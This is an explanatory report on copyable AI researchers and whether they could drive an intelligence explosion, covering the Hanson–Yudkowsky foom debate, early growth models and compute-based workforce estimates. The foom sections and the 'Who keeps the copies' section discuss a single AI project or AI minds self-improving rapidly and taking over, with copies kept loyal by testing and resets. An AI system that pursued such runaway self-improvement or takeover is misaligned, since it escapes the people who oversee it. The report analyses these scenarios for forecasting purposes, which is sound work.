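# Copyable AI researchers and a research workforce that grows with compute

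## The claim and the objection it answers

Research labor, the thinking and technical work that goes into research, has until recently come only from people. People take decades to raise and train, and very little of what they discover shortens that time. For example, a chemist who finds a better catalyst doesn't increase the number of chemists. AI research could be different because a trained AI system can run in as many copies as the available computers allow. If those copies can do AI research, some of their results will let the same computers run more copies, or more capable ones. Research output would then enlarge the workforce that produces the next output, a loop this report calls input feedback.

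Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop in two steps. AI systems expand the effective research workforce of the company that builds them, and that workforce builds better systems, which expand it again. The authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, report that AI systems already write most of the code at such companies. They think the loop could compress years of progress into months, but call the evidence for this preliminary and sometimes mixed.

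One objection, dating to a 2008 debate, is that none of this is new. Firms have always used their tools to build better tools, and no firm has yet pulled far ahead of the rest of the world by doing so.

### Compute, weights and copies

Compute is computing power, which in practice comes from large halls of specialised chips. An AI company uses it to train models, test research ideas and run finished models. In training, the company feeds a model huge amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This is slow and expensive, and the longest training runs now take three months or more. When training ends, the weights are stored as a file.

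Running the finished model is called inference. The model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word, and each token uses some compute. The number of AI researchers a company could run is therefore the number of tokens its chips can generate in a day divided by the number that one researcher's daily work requires. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce this way.

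A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model, and many can run at once from the same stored weights. This is where the economics part company with those of human staff. The ten-thousandth physicist costs about as much to educate as the first. The ten-thousandth copy needs no education at all, only the compute to run it, and when the company improves the weights it can move every copy to the new version at once. (A flaw in the weights reaches every copy too.)

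Copying alone doesn't make a loop, because a fixed stock of chips running a fixed model supports only a fixed number of copies. To get more research labor, the company needs more chips or better software. Chips depend on factories and construction projects that take years. Software is quicker because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an improved system can go back into research almost immediately. Better software improves algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability or work a given amount of compute yields. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice the workforce.

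### The company that improves its own tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, argued in late 2008 over whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Their long series of blog posts makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for this sudden takeoff.

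Hanson began with tools in general rather than AI. He says one type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. Chains of aid can form circles, which are a normal part of economic growth. Occasionally a set of tools improves together unusually fast, but these bursts tend to end quickly. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

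He then asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, repeating this until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

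The closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) described his aim of increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. According to Hanson, the team built computer tools partly to build better ones, and was years ahead of nearly everybody. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. A bigger problem for the theory is that the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

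One failed team is weak evidence, and lack of money may also explain why it stopped. Hanson's explanation is more useful than the case itself. In his post *Friendly Teams*, he argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small insights usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users, which an isolated small group doesn't have. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. He then noted that some people worry that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, will rapidly improve itself and take over, and asked, "But what makes that scenario reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not?"

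Copying is more relevant to this diagnosis than the 2008 posts on UberTool suggest. A lab that runs a very large number of capable copies would no longer be a small team, since on paper it would have a large internal community of tool builders. However, because the copies share weights, they might still keep producing the same few insights, and they would lack the variety of users that an open market supplies.

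### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky answered that the strength of a loop matters far more than its existence. In a comment on another of Hanson's posts, he proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, to a list of things that let one competitor pull ahead. He thought that recursivity, together with the tendency of early wins to make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he did not see that AIs had a greater cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

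He also tried to state Yudkowsky's case in the post *AI Go Foom*. In his version, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which a human brain in practice can't; a mind that can usefully change more of itself grows faster; and a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, wherever it started. Yudkowsky only partly recognised his view in this and offered the analogy of a wheelbarrow instead. If a laborer pushes it at constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly with time. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, that distance grows exponentially. Scientists working on science with brains that stay the same are like the first case, and an AI working on its own methods would be like the second.

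In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that a process that can make significant progress on other processes should either flatline or take off once somebody turns it on itself, and that anything like progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. As a forecast about AI in general, this has not held up well so far. AI systems now do a good part of AI research, and Chan and colleagues still describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. But Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that rewrites itself, and in the labs of 2026 people still do many of the steps in the loop, so the prediction has not yet had a proper test.

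Yudkowsky's (2008) *Sustained Strong Recursion* contains the version of his argument that comes closest to copyable researchers. Chip engineers use computers, so one might say that the chip industry already improves itself. Yudkowsky suggested testing how much this matters by changing the engineers' computers and seeing what happens to the rate of progress. He imagined Intel's engineers working with machines from 1998, or with machines from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to build them. He guessed that the time chips take to double in power, which he put at eighteen months, would become nineteen months in the first case and seventeen in the second, because computing power was not what held the engineers back.

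If the engineers themselves run on the chips as software, the first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months, the eighteen after that take four and a half, and so on. The series adds up to thirty-six months, by which time the formula gives infinite speed. Yudkowsky, who imagined the whole economy running this way, with robots for hands, said the scenario was not realistic. He granted that physics forbids infinite speed and that the curve must flatten somewhere. But the check now gives a very different result, because giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead makes their progress by the calendar 64 times as fast.

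Yudkowsky admitted that the Intel figures are guesses. A commenter who found them badly wrong objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of old machines would probably do, but nobody in the exchange had data. The scenario also makes the engineers faster without adding more of them. Yudkowsky warned that speed and number are not interchangeable, and this applies fully to copies, because ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred do in a hundred years.

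Hanson replied that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not produce accelerating growth, and that he knew of loops that did not. He also thought the model was extremely stark and left out items usually included in even the simplest models of economic growth. Yudkowsky conceded that if the returns are weak enough, the process that feeds on itself can be slower than the original one.

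By the end of the exchange they were closer than their tone suggests. Both accepted that feedback loops are common and that a loop may come to nothing. Economists now working on the question start from the same view. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark that some definitions of recursive self-improvement would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. Chan and colleagues also grant that past technologies had feedback loops, such as better chips powering better chip-design tools. They think AI may differ in how much of the work of building the next generation can be done by the current one. In Yudkowsky's Intel example, computers did some of that work, and engineers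 and factories did the rest.

A harder form of the objection is that the extra researchers might not matter even if we had them. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an undated essay on Magnus Vinding's website, questions the assumption that human software engineers are the main bottleneck to better machines. It argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress, and the task would again be to advance the whole economy. This is a strong point against a feedback loop that needs new chips at every step, but a weaker one against a loop that runs on chips a company already owns, unless the research itself uses up compute faster than better software frees it.

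### How fast human research labor grows

The contrast with ordinary research assumes that the human research workforce grows slowly, which is true at the level of a country. Chan and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 study of research productivity by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, say the US researcher population took seven decades to grow 100-fold. That is a little under 7% a year, or a doubling every ten or eleven years.

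Staff at the leading AI labs has grown much faster. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI finds that total staff at frontier labs grew by a factor of about two to three a year over 2023–2025, and Whitfill and Wu find about the same for Anthropic and OpenAI over 2022–2024. A staff that doubles every year grows 100-fold in under seven years, and one that triples does so in a little over four. The estimates count all employees, and Cunningham and colleagues caution that the number of researchers may have grown faster or slower than headcount, but seven decades is clearly too long an estimate for a single lab.

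Both sets of figures can be right because a lab hires from an existing pool of workers. A company with 3,000 employees that tripled in size every year would have 729,000 after five years. Long before then, it would be competing with its rivals and every other employer of scientists for the same people. A lab's new hires usually leave jobs elsewhere. AI research can grow faster than the whole pool for a while as physicists and programmers move into it, but the pool itself grows only as fast as schools and universities train new people.

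The contrast between chemists and AI copies is only partial, because research can lead to more researchers at ordinary firms too. A successful firm's research brings in revenue, which pays for more researchers. But the firm hires people whom others spent decades training, and when few are available, its money goes more into higher salaries than into additional people. A lab with AI researchers could produce more of them itself.

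Chan and colleagues say that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would grow the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. That is far faster than seven decades, but the slow end of their range is less remarkable beside the four to seven years implied by a lab's recent rate of hiring. That hiring presumably contributed to the labs' recent progress, so copies would first have to make up for the people labs no longer hire. The larger difference would come later, when hiring is limited by the pool of available researchers but better software can still add copies.

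A research workforce that enlarges itself might change only the speed of research, or also its pattern of growth. Yudkowsky illustrated the distinction with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there, whereas reinvesting the payments would make it keep rising. Similarly, if a lab runs a million copies of an AI researcher and their work doesn't expand the workforce further, research speeds up, perhaps a great deal, and then continues at the faster pace. If the copies' discoveries keep adding to their number, the growth rate itself may begin to rise, but only if the added labor outpaces the growing difficulty of each further discovery.

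## What theorists said about copyable minds before 2015

Writers on AI expressed this condition in equations decades before any AI system could do research, starting with the cost of adding a worker.

### Training paid for once

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, noted in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that only the first intelligent machine is expensive to train, because its memory can be copied directly into the next.

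Suppose it costs $1 billion to train an AI worker and $10 an hour in hardware to run each copy. Spread over a million copies, the training comes to $1,000 each. If an hour of a copy's work is worth $50, running another copy is profitable. The best-paid tasks go first, so each additional copy earns a little less, and expansion stops when the last one earns about $10 an hour. By then the price of that kind of work has fallen close to the hardware cost, whether a person or a machine does it.

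*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) analyzed how uploads would affect wages. An upload, now usually called a brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to act as that person would. Building one requires a good model of the brain's small parts but little understanding of how they produce intelligence, so Hanson thought emulations might arrive before human-level AI that programmers design from scratch.

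His example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which can start work immediately, without a childhood or law school. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on its wages, and she keeps agreeing as wages fall to the lowest she would accept. Even a few people like her would push wages in the profession down to near the lowest that any one of them will work for, and copies of that one person would then make up a large share of all contract lawyers. The number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, provided somebody lent the money.

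Wages fall this far only if the copies compete. Hanson pointed out that a family of copies might prefer to decide centrally how many copies to make, and charge enough to recover the cost of its training, as software sellers do. He also thought that a large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which could put it at a disadvantage in trades that reward creativity, as research surely does.

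### Solomonoff's runaway

Solomonoff had already considered what happens when the copyable workers are computer scientists. He assumed that the price of computing power halves every four years with only the existing human community working on it. If somebody then buys enough machines to match that community, the number of computer scientists doubles and the price halves in two years. Each dollar then buys more machines, so the community grows even faster.

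To put this into equations, he let *c* be the size of the community, people and machines together, with the original human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The community grows at the rate of spending times what each dollar buys:

dc/dt = Rx

Computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community:

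d(ln x)/dt = kc

Setting *k* at 0.173 gives one doubling every four years when *c* is 1. Together the equations yield:

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive rate of spending.

Solomonoff estimated that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain, enough to match the human community, would cost $100 million by about 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, *R*, the annual spending divided by that cost, is 0.1. The community then doubles after a little over five years, again in under three, and again in about a year and a half. The formula gives infinity after about eleven years. Cutting *R* a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, only lengthens the time to infinity from about four and a half years to about 21, because human scientists keep making the machines cheaper in the meantime.

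The number of researchers grows in Solomonoff's model, whereas the engineers in Yudkowsky's 2008 Intel scenario think faster with every new chip. Solomonoff's model is therefore an early account of input feedback through copying. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) credits Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec with the idea of letting AI labor feed its own growth, which economists now use in their own models.

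Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would fail before that date, and instead estimated growth of at least 100-fold in the eleven years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Until then it had done so only through radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and he admitted that expecting more of them was a matter of faith.

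Solomonoff also left out other limits on progress. In his model, new machines appear as soon as someone pays for them, with no factory to build first, and experiments take no time. Doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however many there already are and however many of the easier discoveries have already been made. Within a few decades, there was evidence against this last assumption. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold since 1970. If Solomonoff's equation were right, computer prices should have been falling about twenty times as fast by then, but they weren't.

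In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested an error in the opposite direction. Two scientists who work more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, but the parts of a single large machine could share their ideas in every detail, which people can't do in speech. He therefore expected, without measurements to support it, that a machine *n* times as large would be much more than *n* times as productive.

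### Better machines and more of them

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers producing the knowledge that makes computers faster. ("Singularity" here means the date at which a formula goes to infinity.) Moravec first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, then called this surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge may take more computing to search.

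So Moravec tried weaker assumptions. If total computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and the model again produces a singularity. The increase in the number of computers makes the feedback loop strong enough to do this, although Moravec simply assumed that knowledge would increase their number.

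Four years later he replaced the note with *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), in which a quantity grows at a rate equal to itself raised to some power. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher power makes the quantity infinite at a finite time. That time comes later as the power gets closer to 1. In his units, it is 1 for a power of 2 and 10 for a power of 1.1.

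In a November 1999 message, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson complained that exercises of this kind tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research. Anybody can write down equations with or without singularities, and he thought the best guide was the equations that had so far best explained economic growth. Economists usually assume that adding more of one input brings smaller and smaller gains if the others stay fixed. Adding more of every input together may bring increasing gains. Hanson's question was whether the new kind of input would move the whole economy from decreasing to increasing returns.

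### Fast growth across a whole economy

Robin Hanson had already built his own model, which he first presented in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and developed further in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001).

Output in this model depends on labor, ordinary computers, other capital and the general level of technology. Either people or intelligent machines can supply the labor. While intelligent machines are too expensive to build, ordinary computers raise wages by making people more productive. Once intelligent machines are cheap enough, investors keep adding them until each one earns no more than an ordinary computer of the same cost. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

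Hanson chose growth assumptions he considered conservative, including human population growth of 1.5% a year and computer prices that halve every two years. With these values, world output grows by 4.3% a year before the change and 45% after it, so it doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth speeds up because labor, which used to grow only as fast as the population, can now grow as fast as cheaper computers allow. If people keep some jobs to themselves, so that human labor retains a fifth of its former importance in production, output doubles every 27 months.

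Technology improves at fixed rates in these calculations, whatever the machines do. Hanson also tried a version with feedback, in which technology improves with accumulated experience of production. In that version, moving only about a twenty-fifth of labor's weight from people to machines is enough to end steady growth, and the growth rate then rises without limit. He set this version aside to stay conservative. He doubted that one AI project would suddenly take off, but clearly not because he thought copyable workers would make little difference.

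But the model contains a single economy in which anybody can buy machine workers at the going price, so we can't use it to judge whether one project could keep the growth to itself. Hanson gave his reasons for doubting that in *Emulations Go Foom*, a post of 22 November 2008 from his debate with Yudkowsky.

He expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead. Early on, it could cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude, but savings would soon get harder to find, and most would come from many small improvements. Some project would start selling its emulations as soon as they cost substantially less than human professionals, because the revenue would be too large to resist even though selling might leak some of its methods.

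Hanson expected the new workers to speed up the whole world economy, which would settle into a faster growth rate, as it had after the arrival of farming and industry. The leading project might earn its owners trillions of dollars, but he could not see how it would get far enough ahead of its competitors to take over the world.

### Fast growth inside one project

Carl Shulman, who later worked at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008). He considered the choice facing the leading project when an emulated engineer costs less to run than its work would earn. The project can sell that work, but it can also use the engineer to improve emulations. It no longer has to hire outside experts or cooperate with competitors. It can run one emulation at high speed until the emulation has learned a new field, then copy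 it many times. From then on, progress is limited by the supply of hardware rather than experts.

Shulman put this into a short equation too. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that the project has spent on emulation design. Its hardware is *h*, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then:

ds/dt = he

Here *e* depends on *s*, because research makes emulations more efficient. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, the stock of knowledge grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate increases if *e* rises more than proportionally and declines if *e* rises less than proportionally.

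Shulman argued that a project growing steadily would see an immediate explosion if it obtained ten times as much hardware, but his equation implies only that the same sequence of events would happen ten times as fast. This is because *h*, as long as it is fixed, multiplies the whole right-hand side. A project heading for a slowdown would get there sooner. Fitting ten years of progress into one could still be dramatic, but whether progress accelerates depends on how *e* responds to *s*, and he had no data on that.

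His estimate of the first workforce was also too hasty. He reasoned that because an emulation would by then cost less than a highly paid human, a government could run many millions at once by handing over much of its country's computing capacity. At $100,000 a year each, however, one million would cost $100 billion a year. The number a government could run depends on how cheap hardware is by the time the software works.

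### When the software arrives late

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg began with a popular argument that computers as powerful as a brain would soon be cheap and that human-level AI would follow within about two decades. Critics objected that having powerful hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what each side should expect to happen after the first human-level AI.

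If a lack of hardware has been holding AI back, the first human-level system will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. That leaves little for further copies, so the workforce grows only as the makers get more hardware. If software has been the obstacle, computers will have kept getting cheaper while programmers were stuck. With prices halving every two years, the money that would have paid for one copy's hardware will pay for about a thousand copies' after a twenty-year delay. The first working program could then run in many copies, or very fast, almost immediately. In his summary, Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang" and concludes that a late but smooth takeoff is hard to argue for coherently.

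Hanson had anticipated part of this in 1994, when he warned that delaying emulations might make their arrival more sudden because the supporting technology would be more mature. The idea soon became a standard argument for a fast transition. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, gave four main reasons to expect one, including that software can be copied and that, by the time the software is ready, there may already be enough hardware to run AI at far more than human speed.

 

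Sandberg attributed slow progress in software to sequential steps, such as rare insights and experiments whose results researchers must wait for, and thought that hiring more people would not speed these up much. But if extra people did so little to bring about the first AI, extra copies might do equally little to improve it, which would weaken the case for the explosion that is supposed to follow. Running a few copies very fast on the spare hardware avoids part of the problem because it shortens the thinking time, but many of the experiments would still take as long.

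The argument also leaves out the difference between the cost of creating an AI and the cost of running it, which Solomonoff had pointed out in 1985. A project may need all its hardware to train a system, and the same hardware could then run a great many copies. In that case there is some overhang even if hardware was the obstacle.

Yudkowsky put less weight on the number of minds than Shulman did. In a 2008 comment on Hanson's post, he described emulations as people in silicon who would bring more of the same, but faster. He added that anyone who could make them a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade their minds. In 2013, he again treated speed and population as separate sources of progress.

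### Who keeps the copies

Hanson and Shulman agreed that cheap copies would speed up growth, but disagreed about whether the first project to have them could keep control of them. Hanson expected the project's methods to leak and its need for revenue to push it into the market. Shulman answered that it could earn money without releasing the software, by selling music, games and books online that were made by emulations kept on its own computers. He also expected governments to seize the technology if they learned of it.

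Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about loyalty. In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman argued that copying a carefully chosen person was an easy way to build a cartel with unprecedented cohesion and scale. He said the project could test the copies' loyalty and regularly reset them to an earlier saved state. Hanson replied that a profit-seeking company would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Shulman developed his side in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that evolutionary pressures would favor groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Both men were reasoning about copies of human minds, with human motives.

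In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reports that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

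Easy copying can help a leading project or its rivals. A project with the only working software can add researchers by adding computers, while its competitors still have to find and train people. A competitor that obtains the software or develops it independently can build the same kind of workforce as fast as it can get hardware. The size of the lead therefore depends on how long the first project keeps the software to itself and how much of the world's computing power it controls during that time.

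## How many AI researchers a stock of compute can run

In Shulman's 2008 equation, *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and nobody at the time could put a figure on it. For AI systems we can at least try. Outsiders can roughly count an AI company's chips, and testers have recorded how many tokens models spend on research tasks. With these figures we can work out the division described earlier:

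copies = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens needed for one researcher-day of work

If a company's chips generate 1 trillion tokens a day and a researcher's daily work takes 1 million tokens, the company has the equivalent of a million researchers. The number of copies running at once may be smaller, because a copy that runs fast and around the clock could do several days of a researcher's work in one day.

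### What a day of human work costs in tokens

Epoch AI tried this for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), when the company's main model was GPT-5. It used both OpenAI's chips and its customers' usage to estimate the supply of tokens.

OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. About 480,000 of these ran finished models. Chips rarely work at full speed, so Epoch AI assumed these ran at 5% to 30% of their maximum, which gives about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

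The calculation from usage starts with the messages ChatGPT was sending, about 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two results into a median of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a human workday is more of a guess, since people don't think in tokens. Epoch AI estimated that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would supply 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. For translation it may be worth more, because GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than this estimate would assign to a person doing the same work.

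The alternative estimate uses tasks that both people and models have done. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has a set of software tasks with known human completion times. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's supply is enough for 2.4 to 24 million workers.

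Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have filled 7 million jobs.

An older method, similar to Solomonoff's in 1985, divides a stock of compute by the computing power of a human brain. Nobody knows that power with any confidence, but if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would run about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. Part of the gap arises because the 7 million are counted in eight-hour days, while the brains would run day and night. Counted in eight-hour days, the brains would do the work of about 300,000 people, which reduces the gap to a little over twentyfold.

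The rest comes from how much computation a task needs. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in a working day. GPT-5 uses between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ on a day's worth of METR's tasks. The measured figure is the better guide for tasks that a model can already do. There is no such measurement for research that no model can yet do, but the brain at least shows that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, if that estimate of its speed is right.

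### Twenty million researchers, on paper

Chan and colleagues applied the same formula to AI researchers in 2026. They took OpenAI's supply to be on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. For the cost of a researcher-day they used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which testers compare models with human experts. Models wrote an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens there in runs of up to eight hours. So:

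10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten in either direction, they give a range from 2 million to 200 million.

This is nearly three times Epoch AI's median, from about half as many tokens, because Chan and colleagues assume that each worker uses fewer tokens per day. Epoch AI's seven million workers share 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 2.7 million each, more than five times the figure Chan and colleagues use.

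The figure of half a million tokens may well be too low, because it counts only what the models wrote. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, quotes RE-Bench figures showing that the models also read about 29 million tokens in an average eight-hour run, and that the run cost about $123, against $1,855 for a human expert. Reading is much cheaper per token than writing, and a well-built system can store what it has read instead of processing it again. Still, at the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI gives for GPT-5's output, half a million written tokens would cost only $5, so reading probably made up most of the $123.

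As a rough check, 20 million researchers at $123 a day each would cost about $900 billion a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The $123 includes the model seller's profit, and prices have dropped a lot since those runs, so the cost today would be much lower. But it would have to be about one-eighteenth of that estimate for OpenAI's whole compute budget to cover it.

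*Compute as People* also makes an estimate without counting tokens. On METR's tasks, $80 of model use did about as much work as 13 hours of human labor, which comes to roughly $6 per hour of labor replaced. Amazon charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so half an hour on one chip was worth an hour of expert work. At this rate, the 480,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would do the work of 960,000 experts at any moment, or about 2.9 million eight-hour workdays every day. This is a little under half of Epoch AI's median, which is close for estimates of this kind. The result depends on the price of the chip. If an H100 costs half as much to rent, $6 buys twice the chip time and the count falls by half.

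### Running costs and paying customers

Chan and colleagues say their main assumption is that an expert-level system will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. It could easily need more, because a better model may use more computation for each token or more tokens for each task. Every tenfold rise in the compute needed cuts the workforce to a tenth. According to *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, if an AI with general human-level ability needs a lot of compute to run, only a few copies will exist at first and the world will look virtually unchanged, whereas hundreds of millions could start work at once if it needs little.

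The chips in these estimates are also already used for other work. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI's calculation from usage counts tokens that customers already receive. OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT to use all of that capacity for research, and it would lose revenue that helps pay for the chips. The rest of its compute, about half the total in 2025, went to training and experiments.

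The table shows how many AI researchers OpenAI could run on a tenth of its inference capacity, and how many it could run if each needed ten times as much compute as the estimates assume.

| Estimate | All inference capacity | A tenth for research | A tenth for research, at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Epoch AI, median | 7 million | 700,000 | 70,000 |
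| Epoch AI, high end | 300 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| Chan and colleagues, low end | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Chan and colleagues, central | 20 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Chan and colleagues, high end | 200 million | 20 million | 2 million |

Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier labs together employ about 10,000 people, not all of whom do research. Even in the last column, the central estimates give OpenAI an AI workforce 7 to 20 times that size. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, though, the AI workforce would be smaller than the human one. Reaching the popular figure of "millions" of AI researchers would therefore require AI experts that take little compute to run, or a lab willing to turn customers away.

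A tenth is only an illustration, and the real share is probably rising. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson (2026), values the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use at the prices customers would pay. Monthly doubling can't last long, since a year of it would mean a 4,096-fold increase, but for now research use is growing much faster than the company's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is also growing much faster than supply, which raises the revenue a lab gives up for every token it keeps for itself.

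### More copies, faster copies or longer thinking

Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, enough to run 4.4 million copies at once if each generates 50 tokens a second. Human thought at 380 words a minute is about 8 tokens a second, so by this crude measure a copy is six times as fast as a person. It also works three times as many hours, so one copy does the work of 18 people, and 4.4 million copies do the work of about 80 million people again. On METR's tasks, the same copy does the work of only about half a person to five people, because it uses so many more tokens to do a day's work.

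If the lab wanted copies that run at 500 tokens a second, on paper it could run 440,000 of them and get the same amount of work done. In practice it would get fewer, because running each copy faster means processing requests in smaller batches. A chip generates the most tokens when it handles many requests together, since it can fetch the model's weights from memory once and apply them to the whole batch. With a smaller batch, each request finishes sooner, but the chip generates fewer tokens in total. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* compares this tradeoff to the engineering rule that you can have only two of "fast, big, or cheap". Artificial Analysis measures the tradeoff and, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, publishes the settings for each chip system that no other setting beats on both total output and speed per request.

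Whether a lab does better with many slower copies or fewer fast ones depends on the work. A lab with a hundred unrelated ideas to check can give each to a separate copy. A long proof, or debugging in which every step depends on the one before, gains more from a single fast copy. The lab can also run a mix of fast and slow copies, as Shulman suggested for emulations.

A lab can also use its tokens for longer thinking. A copy might use 5 million tokens on a problem instead of half a million, so the lab gets through a tenth as many problems but may get better answers. In the formula, this raises the compute needed for a researcher-day. This is worthwhile if one excellent result is worth more than ten ordinary ones, and Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. But extra thinking can't always make up for a lack of ability. Epoch AI observed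 in 2025 that AI systems couldn't do many tasks that people could, however much inference compute the systems used.

A lab can also choose between running a few copies of its best model and many copies of one that needs less compute. Li and Bye (2026) show how much this choice matters in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They estimated how many agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, the world's new AI chips could support. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production, to work out how many GB300 chips, a recent Nvidia design, manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run.

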